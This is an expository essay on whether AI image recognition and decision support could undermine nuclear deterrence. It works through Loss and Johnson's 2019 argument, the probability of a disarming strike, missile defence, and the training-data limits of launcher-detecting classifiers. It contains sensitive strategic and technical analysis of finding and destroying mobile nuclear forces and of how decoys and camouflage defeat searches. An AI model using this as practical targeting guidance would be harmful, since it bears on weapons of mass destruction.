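# Can AI Be Trusted to Support Nuclear Deterrence? Data, Reliability and Strategic Stability

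## What nuclear deterrence requires and the case against relying on AI

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons, and each needs its rivals to believe that a first strike would bring a nuclear reply. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on that belief in two ways. Software that recognises objects in satellite and drone images might help one state find another's hidden weapons. Software that interprets sensor data or advises commanders might take part in a state's own decisions about nuclear use. Mistakes must be rare in both tasks. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argued that AI could not find hidden weapons well enough to upset deterrence, because the search requires almost perfect results, which AI achieves only under conditions that an adversary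 will not provide. They wrote before the present generation of AI systems, and they said little about how their reasoning applies to a state's own warning and decisions.

### Deterrence by retaliation

A state that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack would not need to fear a nuclear reply. If a few weapons would survive, the attacker has to weigh what it hopes to gain against the loss of some of its own cities, and hardly any gain is worth that. Deterrence therefore depends on having nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike force. The United States and the Soviet Union each had one for much of the Cold War. The result was mutual assured destruction, which *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes as a condition that both powers hoped to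 escape and neither had adopted as its strategy.

Both looked for ways out, including counterforce, meaning attacks on an adversary's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Some counterforce attacks are meant to limit damage by destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce retaliation without eliminating it, and American doctrine has long made room for this in case deterrence fails. A disarming strike is meant to leave the adversary unable to retaliate at all. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) explains that a state trying to limit damage gains something from every weapon it destroys, while a state trying to disarm its enemy has to be certain of destroying or disabling all of them, since even one working warhead could do unacceptable harm. Loss observed that no country had ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal, and attributed this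 to the difficulty of being sure that a first strike would find every weapon.

### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways states protect their nuclear weapons from attack. Hardening shields weapons with concrete and steel, concealment hides them or keeps them moving, and redundancy means having so many weapons, of different kinds, that an attacker cannot hit them all.

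A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground. It relies on hardening to survive an attack because it cannot move and an attacker can learn its position years in advance. For most of the Cold War, long-range missiles were too inaccurate to destroy a silo reliably, even when its position was known. Lieber and Press estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. They attribute the increase to better missile guidance and better methods of determining the submarine's own position.

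A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and moves to avoid being found. It has little protection against a nearby nuclear explosion, so its survival depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. But it cannot go everywhere. Russia's road-mobile SS-27 missile is about 22 metres long and weighs 47 tonnes, and North Korea's Hwasong-15, of similar size, travels on a nine-axle vehicle that cannot cross much of the country's terrain. Loss concludes that such launchers will stay largely confined to roads, which narrows the search. They also need support vehicles and an open channel for receiving a launch order.

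Submarines have far more room to hide, and water conceals them better than camouflage conceals a truck, but they can still be vulnerable. Lieber and Press point out that the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea during some periods of the Cold War.

Geist and Lohn explain that nuclear powers came to rely more on mobile launchers and submarines because silos were no longer safe. This shift is why AI matters to the debate. Silos can be found without image recognition, but an attacker who wanted to disarm Russia, China or North Korea would need to find forces protected mainly by being hidden, and AI has quickly become better at finding things in large quantities of sensor data.

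### Command, warning and crises

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack deter only if someone can order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures for warning of an attack, deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and ordering their use. Within NC3, early warning uses satellites and radars to detect and assess a missile attack before the missiles land.

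Early warning gives a government the option of launching its own missiles before the attacker's arrive. The less a government trusts its forces to survive an attack, the more tempting this option becomes. Geist and Lohn saw this in Russia, where worry about whether mobile missiles would survive helped to revive large silo-based ones that Russian leaders would probably have to launch while an attack was still under way. A state that plans to launch this early is vulnerable to false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening, and the officer on watch had to judge whether the report was real. He decided it was false.

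Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first when war seems near. It breaks down when a government fears that it must use its weapons or lose them, or sees a chance to disarm the other side. First-strike stability is a narrower concept that compares how each side would fare by striking first or second and ignores leaders' psychology. The two can conflict. Geist and Lohn note that swift, automatic and overwhelming retaliation is the best deterrent to a surprise attack but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when governments move forces to send signals and may misread one another.

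The broader term for all of this is strategic stability, which Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses to mean a balance in which no side feels any need to start or escalate a war unless it has deliberately chosen to. He admits the idea is much clearer in the abstract than in particular cases.

### How a classifier learns and how it errs

Older AI systems followed "if this, then that" rules that programmers wrote by hand. Nobody can write a satisfactory list of rules for recognising a missile launcher from above, at every angle and in every light. Machine learning systems instead derive the rule from examples. The systems at issue here are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories.

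To train an image classifier, people collect images and label each one, for instance as "launcher" or "not a launcher". The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers to guess the label for each image. It compares its guesses with the labels, and a training procedure alters the numbers slightly to bring the guesses closer, repeating this many times. Developers then test the program on labelled images it has not seen. The finished classifier judges new images using a statistical summary of how the launchers in its training images differed from everything else in those images, rather than a definition of a launcher.

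The classifier usually gives each new image a score, which its developers treat as a degree of confidence. The user decides how high the score must be before the system reports a launcher. The system can fail to report a real target or attack, which is a false negative, or report one that is not there, which is a false positive.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst runs the system on images of 10 launchers and 990 ordinary trucks, and it flags 8 of the launchers and 20 of the trucks as launchers. It has made 2 false negatives and 20 false positives. The analyst can lower the score required to flag a launcher, which may catch the 2 it missed but will also flag more trucks. Raising the score flags fewer trucks but misses more launchers. For a given classifier, changing the required score only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the developers need a better classifier or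 better data.

### The argument of 2019

Rafael Loss worked at the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Joseph Johnson, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Brigham Young University, had worked at the same centre and had served in Iraq with the Army National Guard. Their essay appeared in September 2019 in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine. It grew out of a discussion at Livermore, where the centre had hosted a workshop on AI and strategic stability a year earlier. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarised the workshop.

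The fear that AI could help a state find its adversary's retaliatory forces had recent origins. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to help analysts keep up with drone video from Iraq and Syria. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said AI lets a military "find the needle in the haystack". Strategists reasoned that if AI could find an insurgent's truck, it might also find a missile launcher. Lieber and Press had listed AI among the technologies that compound the effect of better sensors and more accurate weapons. At workshops held in 2017 by RAND, an American research organisation, one group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target an adversary's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent expert on machine learning, disagreed because it thought an adversary could always find ways to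 fool the AI.

Other writers had recently proposed an American "dead hand", an AI-enabled system for nuclear command and control. This also worried Loss and Johnson, who thought such proposals showed a poor grasp of the technology, but they mentioned it only in passing and spent the essay on the search for hidden forces.

Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A disarming strike needs near-perfect confidence that it will find and destroy the adversary's nuclear weapons, because the prospect of a single surviving warhead would make any leader hesitate.
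2. AI reaches near-perfect performance only in settings that are predictable or even controlled.
3. The search for hidden nuclear forces is neither predictable nor controlled.
4. Therefore AI by itself will not make a disarming strike feasible, and so will not undo nuclear deterrence.

They used "AI" to mean mainly automated image recognition, the sort of classifier described above. Loss says so explicitly in his longer report, which works through a hypothetical search for North Korean launchers.

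The demand for near-perfect confidence is a point about strategy and would apply equally to human analysts searching without computers, whereas the claim that AI needs predictable settings is about technology. Loss and Johnson support the second claim by arguing that images of launchers make poor training data and that no algorithm can fully make up for poor data. Progress since 2019 is most likely to have weakened this part of their case, and they were not quite consistent about how long they expected it to hold. They call the limits "inherent", which suggests they are permanent, but also say they will hold "for the foreseeable future", which is a forecast. In his own report, Loss allows that future improvements might resolve the shortcomings and warns only against exaggerated optimism. The evidence needed to test the claim depends on whether it is read as a theorem about machine learning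 or as a judgment on the systems of 2019.

The search is described as unpredictable mainly because the adversary can hide launchers, change their appearance or corrupt the data from which the classifier learns. A disarming strike also happens only once. A company can correct a faulty image classifier after customers report errors, but an attacker would learn how well its classifier worked from the number of missiles the adversary launched in retaliation.

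The words "by itself" matter in the conclusion because Loss and Johnson left open how image recognition would combine with other new technologies. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied within weeks that the rest of a military makes up for some of AI's weaknesses. Loss and Johnson also conceded that a leader might one day judge an imperfect counterforce capability good enough to use, especially one who had too much faith in missile defences. This concession weakens their inference, which assumes that leaders will hold back unless they are nearly certain of success. The assumption is sound for a leader who is free to do nothing, but a leader who believes that an enemy attack is hours away is comparing a flawed strike with absorbing the enemy's whole arsenal. Loss accepts that such a leader might choose the flawed strike to limit the damage.

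The fear remains. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one side disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation.

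### Two jobs for AI

Loss and Johnson's conclusion is reassuring because they asked whether AI could find an adversary's forces. Unreliability in that task protects deterrence, since launchers that the software misses can still retaliate, and an attacker who knows this does not strike. AI may also support a state's own warning and decisions, by detecting missile launches in sensor data or by advising leaders on whether to escalate. Unreliability in these tasks endangers deterrence, because the same two kinds of error have quite different consequences here than in the search for an adversary's forces.

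| Job | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an adversary's nuclear forces | A launcher survives the strike and can retaliate | The attacker wastes weapons on a truck or a decoy |
| Warning of an attack on one's own country | Leaders learn of a real attack too late, or only when missiles land | Leaders see an attack that is not happening and may respond to it |

An attacker can also choose when to strike. It can wait, check the software's findings against other intelligence, and call off the strike if doubts remain. A warning system, by contrast, has to work at all times, and when it reports an attack, the people who receive the report have only minutes to judge whether it is correct.

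Geist and Lohn draw the same contrast by asking which state's misplaced trust does the harm. Where AI tracks launchers, they worry that the state that owns the launchers may overestimate the tracking system and take dangerous steps to protect its forces. So even in tracking, unreliable AI protects deterrence only to the extent that the launchers' owner knows it is unreliable. Where AI advises on decisions, the more harmful mistake is for the state using the system to think it works when it does not.

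Applying Loss and Johnson's premises to warning and decisions extends their argument beyond the case they made. They gave some support for doing so when they wrote that poor data and technical constraints also limit AI on "other problem sets requiring near-perfect levels of confidence". But in the same essay they also suggested that AI could arguably increase states' confidence in their early warning and reduce the pressure to use nuclear weapons early in a conflict. They did not explain how a technology with those limits would justify that confidence.

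Other writers have independently made part of the extension. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) argues that machine learning brings significant risks to the nuclear enterprise, including command and control, and that some of these risks are inherent in the method. Horowitz observes that developers of a warning algorithm would have to train it on simulated data because no large record of nuclear attacks exists.

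The extension also raises the question of how reliable a system must be. An attacker considering a disarming strike can demand near-certainty before acting and lose nothing by holding back, but a state cannot go without early warning until a perfect system exists. It already relies on software and on tired or frightened people, and both make mistakes. Geist and Lohn point out that the lack of real nuclear attacks to learn from handicaps human judgment as well as machines. Participants in their workshops expected AI to eventually become less error-prone than people at such tasks, and thought the most dangerous time would be just after states first adopted it.

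## How accurate a disarming strike would have to be

Loss and Johnson did not put a number on "near-perfect". Elementary probability gives one, but only under assumptions that no real attacker could take for granted. The launcher numbers and success rates in the example below are illustrative, not estimates of a real arsenal.

### The odds of leaving nothing

Suppose an adversary has N mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is then p^N, and on average N(1 − p) launchers survive.

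With 100 launchers, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each launcher (p) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9995 | 0.05 | 95% |

A weapon system that succeeds nine times in ten would be excellent in most kinds of war, but in a disarming strike it gives the attacker only about one chance in 38,000 of escaping retaliation. To be 95 percent sure that nothing survives, the attacker must miss no more than about one launcher in 2,000.

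A disarming strike against a small arsenal can be less accurate. With 10 launchers, a p of 0.995 for each gives a 95 percent chance of destroying them all. For a related reason, Press (2023) warns in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that cuts in nuclear arsenals may now make disarming strikes easier, whereas arms controllers used to assume that smaller forces were safer.

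Glaser and Fetter (2016) estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that an American first strike would destroy all of China's roughly 20 silo-based DF-5A missiles, and at least a 90 percent chance that no more than one would survive. If the silos' fates are independent, the 55 to 95 percent range corresponds to a probability p of destroying each silo between about 0.97 and 0.997. An increase of less than three percentage points in p therefore raises the chance of destroying every missile from 55 to 95 percent. Even for silos, which are the easy case, the estimate holds only if American intelligence has identified every one.

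### Finding, tracking and destroying

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, track it until a weapon arrives, and then hit it hard enough. The probability of destroying it, p, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, p is about 0.97. On average, about three launchers out of 100 then survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 percent. To raise p to 0.9995, each step would have to succeed about 99.98 percent of the time.

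Attackers have improved most at destroying targets. Press estimates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance today. Planners could once assign no more than two ballistic missile warheads to a target, because one explosion could wreck the next warhead to arrive. Press argues that better accuracy has largely removed this limit. If the warheads fail independently, a third would raise today's chance of destroying the silo from 96 percent to about 99 percent.

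An attacker who knows a launcher's position only roughly can also use extra warheads to bombard the whole area, as Green, Long and colleagues (2017) point out in an exchange of letters with Glaser and Fetter. But no number of warheads helps against a launcher that the attacker has not found, so p cannot exceed the share of launchers that the search finds. With the hypothetical classifier described earlier, which flagged 8 of 10 launchers, p could be at most 0.80 even if every weapon worked perfectly.

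The attacker can search more than once. If each search misses 20 percent of launchers and the misses are independent, three searches together miss only 0.8 percent. But the misses may not be independent. Another search will probably find a launcher that the first missed by chance, but well-camouflaged launchers may stay hidden however often the attacker looks.

### Errors that share a cause

Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme in the 1980s to build a mobile missile and launcher into a vehicle that looked from outside like a common semi-trailer truck. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary semi-trailers used Soviet roads. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have told the missile trucks apart from them, and a search that missed one missile truck would probably have missed them all.

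A shared cause of this kind changes the odds of complete success without changing the average number of survivors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the adversary has a camouflage method that defeats every search, in which case all 100 launchers survive. Otherwise the attacker destroys every one. Each launcher still has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still 10. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 percent to 90 percent, while any failure leaves the attacker facing the whole arsenal.

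The chance of destroying every launcher can also be lower than if each had the average p. This happens whenever outcomes are independent but some launchers are harder to destroy than others. Suppose the adversary has perfectly disguised exactly 10 of its 100 launchers, and the attacker is certain to destroy the other 90. The average is again 10 survivors, but the attacker has no chance of destroying all 100.

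Like camouflage, the defender's readiness is a shared cause that changes p for the entire force at once. Glaser and Fetter report that China in peacetime kept its mobile missiles in garrison and stored the warheads separately. An attacker who struck without warning would find the launchers at known locations. If China had dispersed them first, every one would be harder to hit. Pimpale concludes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that tracking mobile launchers matters only when the defender is on alert.

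This somewhat changes Loss and Johnson's argument. A search with a high average error rate might still have a good chance of complete success, so the 0.9995 in the table is not a fixed requirement. The attacker would instead need to be nearly certain that the adversary has no countermeasure capable of defeating the whole search. Reaching that certainty would depend on intelligence gathering as much as on software, and it may be no easier. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state may never use its full set of countermeasures in peacetime exercises, which leaves the attacker with little basis for confidence.

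### Numbers the attacker may not know

The formula also assumes that the attacker knows N. If there is a 10 percent chance that the adversary has a launcher the attacker doesn't know about, the chance of destroying every launcher cannot exceed 90 percent, whatever the value of p.

China has long relied on this kind of doubt. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) analyses its strategy in terms of "first strike uncertainty", the probability that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. In the simple model this is 1 − p^N. Wu puts the attacker's ignorance of the number and location of the weapons first among its sources. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties, because each had enough weapons to retaliate anyway. Wu argues that the same openness would weaken deterrence for a state with a small arsenal.

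Launchers may carry more than one warhead. Glaser and Fetter cite estimates that some DF-5A missiles carry three. If every launcher in the example carried three, a p of 0.99 would leave an average of three warheads instead of one. The chance that none survived would stay at 37 percent, since it depends only on the launchers, but the attacker would suffer more damage if any launcher survived.

Some surviving missiles, however, may be unable to fire. Wu wrote in 2013 that China's mobile missiles could launch only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand, so an attacker who destroyed all the sites could in theory prevent even missiles it had never found from launching. An attack on the command system might have a similar effect. These possibilities favour the attacker, but they also add to what it would have to be sure of.

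### Whether one surviving warhead deters

All of this matters only if the attacker has to destroy every warhead. Loss and Johnson assume it does, because they think a single surviving warhead would be enough to deter an attack.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the classic statement of this view. Glaser and Fetter quote his 1969 remark that any real leader would see a decision costing even one city as "a catastrophic blunder". Bundy thought that analysts who treated the loss of dozens of cities as an acceptable choice were living in an unreal world. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, though reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. He was talking about whether the Americans would be willing to retaliate, not whether their weapons would survive.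 But if a 5 percent risk deters in this case as well, the attacker needs more than a 95 percent chance of leaving no weapons to retaliate with, which again requires a p of about 0.9995.

China's experience gives some support to the premise that a small risk of retaliation deters. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984 and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Chinese retaliation was far from assured in these models, which suggests that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low. Nobody attacked China in those years, which is consistent with the premise but just as consistent with nobody having wanted to attack. China's satisfaction with its own deterrent is also weak evidence of what its rivals thought.

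Press divides experts into optimists, who think that even a small chance of retaliation will deter an attack, and pessimists, who think that deterrence has to hold against a desperate or enraged enemy in the worst moments of a war. Scholars are often optimists, but almost all nuclear states have tried to build forces that would be certain to survive a disarming strike. Press notes that China, for years the exception, has begun to do the same.

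The more serious difficulty is the desperate leader Loss had in mind. This leader expects a massive attack and might strike first to limit the damage. Glaser and Fetter distinguish what would deter a leader in peacetime from what would make a strike worthwhile for a leader who expects to be attacked, and they set a standard for how much such a strike must reduce the damage.

Glaser and Fetter illustrate the difference with a memorandum from Clark Clifford, secretary of defense under President Johnson. Clifford claimed that if a first strike and missile defences could reduce American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviets would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think he was probably wrong, because it is hard to name anything a president would do at the risk of 10 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million. But they accept that a war with 120 million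 dead would be significantly worse.

The thresholds for damage limitation against China range from ten warheads on ten cities to 40 megatons' worth of warheads on cities, enough to kill about a fifth of Americans. Even the low end is catastrophic: ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of national output. But limiting retaliation to ten warheads requires a far less accurate strike than preventing it entirely. In the worked example, with one warhead per launcher, a p of 0.94 gives about a 96 percent chance that ten or fewer launchers survive. An attacker who accepts that outcome can have a miss rate more than a hundred times as high as one who insists that no launchers survive.

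Other scholars reject thresholds altogether. In the same exchange of letters, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that damage limitation is a matter of degree, and that any president would want to save as many people as possible. Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that a state can gain from the ability to limit damage without being sure it would work, as long as a rival believes the state would be readier to gamble in the last resort. Glaser and Fetter granted that this lowers the requirement but replied that a doubtful capability should frighten a rival less. They also thought that saving some lives in a country that might never function again would not justify seeking the capability, since the effort would itself make nuclear war more likely.

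How much an imperfect AI would matter depends on who is right in this dispute. Suppose better image recognition raised p from 0.70 to 0.90. The chance of a complete success would remain negligible, so on Loss and Johnson's premise nothing important would have changed. But the average number of survivors would fall from 30 to 10, which on Kroenig's view is a large gain. Loss and Johnson's premise is a poor guide to what states will try to build or fear a rival is building. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, for instance, Lieber and Press (2017) urged the United States to improve its ability to attack nuclear forces.

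### What missile defence adds

A state that expects to intercept the survivors can tolerate a less accurate strike. If interceptors stop each surviving warhead with probability d, and each launcher carries one warhead, the chance that a given warhead gets through is (1 − p)(1 − d). For 100 launchers, the chance that no warhead lands is:

| p | No defence | Interceptors stop 50% | Interceptors stop 90% |
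|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 0.97 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 61% | 90% |

Interceptors that stop 90 percent of warheads have the same effect as cutting the number of launchers the strike misses by 90 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of escaping retaliation, the attacker would then need to destroy each launcher with a probability p of about 0.995 instead of about 0.9995.

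These figures assume that the attacker's missile defence never runs out of interceptors. In practice the supply is limited, so the defence works better when a first strike has left fewer warheads to engage. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, put the American homeland system at 44 to 64 interceptors. If the system fires four at each warhead, 64 interceptors can engage only 16 warheads. In a full attack by 100 single-warhead missiles, 84 warheads would face no interceptors. After a first strike with a p of 0.90, an average of 10 would remain, and the system could engage all of them. Li and Wu use this effect to explain why China is concerned about a system much too small to stop its whole arsenal. Putting multiple warheads on each missile would partly offset the effect. If the 10 surviving missiles carried three warheads each, 14 of the 30 warheads would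 face no interceptors.

The interceptors' performance is much less certain than their number. Pimpale gives each American interceptor a 55 percent chance of success. Four independent shots at that rate would stop a warhead about 96 percent of the time, but interceptors, like searches, can fail for a shared reason. A missile can release light balloons that look like warheads to a radar in front of them. If the defence cannot tell the two apart, it has to spread its interceptors across all the objects or risk firing all four at a balloon. Li and Wu add that the United States has been placing radars where they can view Chinese warheads from other directions. The THAAD missile defence radar in South Korea, for example, would view them from behind, where a cheap decoy may look different from a warhead. China could then build better decoys, but they would cost more.

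Press expects improved radars and interceptors to create, for the first time, a real possibility of what he calls "mopping up" the few weapons that survive a strike. Pimpale goes further and makes the whole scheme depend on missile defence. In that mid-2030s scenario, AI speeds up engineering so much that a superpower can afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit. This is a projection about the cost of research and manufacturing, and nobody has built anything like it. But it describes a way AI could weaken deterrence without becoming near-perfect at recognising launchers, and Loss and Johnson's claims about image data do not apply to it.

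Overconfidence in missile defence, which Loss and Johnson warned about, could be dangerous. At a p of 0.99, a leader who believes that interceptors stop 90 percent of warheads would calculate a 90 percent chance that nothing lands. If the interceptors actually stop only half, the chance is 61 percent.

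## Training data on missile launchers and whether algorithms can make up for its gaps

When Loss and Johnson wrote, the Pentagon was already working on the kind of search they doubted. A June 2018 Reuters investigation, which Egypt Independent ran as *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*, described several classified programmes that used AI to look for signs of a coming missile launch and to track mobile launchers. The Trump administration proposed to more than triple one programme's budget to $83 million. The work included a pilot project on North Korea, and the military was testing an early prototype of a launcher-tracking system. Some officials expected parts of the effort to be usable in the early 2020s. Reuters gave no figures for how well any of it worked.

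William Roberts, who ran automation and AI at the American agency that analyses satellite images, told Reuters that its researchers had made progress in using AI to detect whether a target was in a picture. He said companies could accept software that was "half right", but his agency "can't be wrong".

Loss and Johnson thought that data would be an obstacle because photographs of commercial trucks are plentiful, but verified pictures of mobile launchers are few and may not cover every model. They gave no count, and outsiders do not know how many pictures intelligence agencies hold. Even a large collection could have gaps. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that a vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the radar, the ground underneath, and parts that move or come off, such as turrets and fuel tanks.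 They consider it infeasible to collect enough real measurements to cover all the combinations.

### Class imbalance

If a training set has 100 launchers and 9,900 trucks, a program that labels everything a truck is right 99 percent of the time. A classifier trained for overall accuracy can therefore do well by seldom reporting a launcher, and it will label most doubtful images as trucks. Loss expects this problem, known as class imbalance, to produce false negatives.

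As a standard correction, developers can set the training procedure to count a missed launcher as 99 mistakes and a wrongly flagged truck as one. If an image has a probability q of showing a launcher, labelling it a truck then counts as 99q mistakes on average, and labelling it a launcher counts as 1 − q. The classifier therefore does best by flagging the image whenever q is above 1 percent. Without the weights, the cut-off is 50 percent. Developers could get much the same result without changing the training by lowering the score required to flag an image.

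The weighted classifier produces more false positives. Of every 100 images with a q of 5 percent, 5 show launchers and 95 show trucks. The unweighted classifier misses all 5 launchers, while the weighted one catches them but also flags all 95 trucks. Loss and Johnson are therefore right about the direction of the bias that imbalance causes, but this bias is easy to reverse. The lack of variety is harder to fix. If the 100 launcher pictures show only two models in summer, counting each picture 99 times does not help the classifier recognise a third model, or either of the two in snow.

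In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on real satellite images to find Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites and the objects on them, including launch vehicles. They had 2,733 images of launchers and used 2,272 images of nearby ground as negative examples. In testing, the network missed about 3 launchers in 1,000. The researchers then added missiles and empty launch pads to the negative examples, until there were about four negatives for every launcher. The miss rate rose to about 25 in 1,000, while the false positive rate stayed at about 6 in 1,000.

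The researchers had expected a decline because the new negatives looked like launchers, but adding them also changed the balance of the training set, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. The launchers were also fairly easy to find because they stood on prepared sites with a recognisable layout. A missile truck on a forest road would be harder to find.

### Why most reports of a rare target are wrong

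The share of a classifier's reports that are correct depends on the base rate, which here is how common launchers are among the vehicles it examines. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 launchers moving among 1,000,000 trucks, and a classifier detects 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the trucks. It flags 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so only about 9 percent of its reports are correct.

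In general, with L launchers, T trucks, a detection rate D and a false positive rate F, the share of correct reports is DL / (DL + FT). Keeping everything else in the example the same and changing only the false positive rate gives:

| False positive rate | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

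Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The classifier in the example is right about 99.9 percent of the time, but even a program that never reports a launcher is right 99.99 percent of the time. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an algorithm that recognises mobile targets with an accuracy of 95 percent or higher, but such a figure means little for a search unless we know how rare the targets are.

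Cannaday and colleagues found that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when real sites are rare. Their search area covered about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China and held 16 known missile sites. In tests with four negative examples for every site, their network was right more than 99 percent of the time. They then ran it over 19.7 million overlapping squares of imagery. It flagged only about one square in 9,500, and the flagged squares clustered into 354 candidate sites. These included all 16 known sites, but the other 338 were false, so only 4.5 percent of the candidates were correct.

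The researchers then searched around each candidate for features expected at a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launchers. One way of combining these clues kept all 16 real sites and cut the false ones to 39. Another cut the false ones to 11 but missed one real site. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and chose those that performed best on this same area, so results would probably be worse in a new area. Sixteen sites are also too few to establish a high detection rate. A system that finds only 83 percent of sites on average would still find all 16 about one time in 20.

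An attacker may be able to tolerate many false reports, because people can check them quickly. In an earlier search of the same coast, people checked about 2,100 candidates in about 42 minutes, which was 81 times faster than searching the imagery by eye. Checking helps much less with false negatives, because nobody reviews a launcher that the software has not reported. It can also add false negatives by rejecting real launchers. If a second, independent check in the illustration had the same error rates as the first, it would cut the 1,000 false reports to 1 but would leave only about 90 of the 100 launchers identified. If a single surviving warhead is enough to deter, missing those ten launchers matters far more than ruling out 999 trucks.

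### Launchers made by computer

If real pictures are scarce, developers can make artificial ones. Loss and Johnson considered warped copies of real launcher images and expected them to replace false negatives with false positives, because the classifier would begin to flag trucks that resembled the warped launchers. Whether this happens depends on how good the artificial images are. A picture that correctly shows a launcher from a new angle adds information about launchers, but a badly distorted one can make it harder for the classifier to tell launchers from trucks.

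Simulation has worked much better than warping. For *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) downloaded three-dimensional models of ten vehicle types, including tanks, a bulldozer and a truck. Their simulator calculated how radar waves would bounce off each vehicle and the ground around it. A single graphics card produced 21,600 images in less than ten minutes, showing each vehicle at half-degree steps around a full circle and from three heights. The team trained classifiers on these images alone and tested them on 3,203 real radar images taken from an aircraft.

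The classifiers identified the vehicle correctly 86 percent of the time, or 87 percent when the training images included nine kinds of simulated ground. In a 2025 paper, the same group reached almost 88 percent by combining two simulators. Earlier attempts by other teams scored between 55 and 71 percent when they relied on simulated images, though not all used the same test. The French defence ministry helped fund the 2026 work.

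Small differences between simulated and real data can still reduce accuracy a lot. When Camus and colleagues left out the radar echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, accuracy fell to 78 percent. Simulating perfectly flat ground gave 79 percent, and nine different rough surfaces gave between 82 and 86 percent. As far as the researchers know, all the real vehicles stood in the same field, so the test could not show how the classifiers would perform on varied terrain. They also describe another group's method that reached almost 95 percent when the simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones, but only 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test.

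These results weaken the claim that artificial images merely exchange one error for another. They do not refute it, because the experiments did not measure false positives in ordinary traffic. Every test image contained one of the ten vehicles that the classifier had learned, whereas most vehicles in a real search would be of other kinds. A country might also struggle to obtain an accurate model of a launcher that its adversary keeps secret.

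### Shape and function

Loss thought the more fundamental problem was that a picture shows a vehicle's shape, while an attacker wants to know its function. He and Johnson thought people could often infer function from appearance, but that AI still struggled to do so. However, a classifier can identify launchers without understanding what they are for, as long as they have a visible feature that other vehicles lack. A vehicle that carries and raises a 22-metre missile must be long and strong, and an uncovered intercontinental missile on its back is hard to confuse with a load of timber.

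A vehicle's surroundings can also reveal its purpose. In its anti-aircraft search, the Missouri team used launch pads and missiles as evidence of what kind of place the network had found. A launcher parked alone under trees offers fewer such clues.

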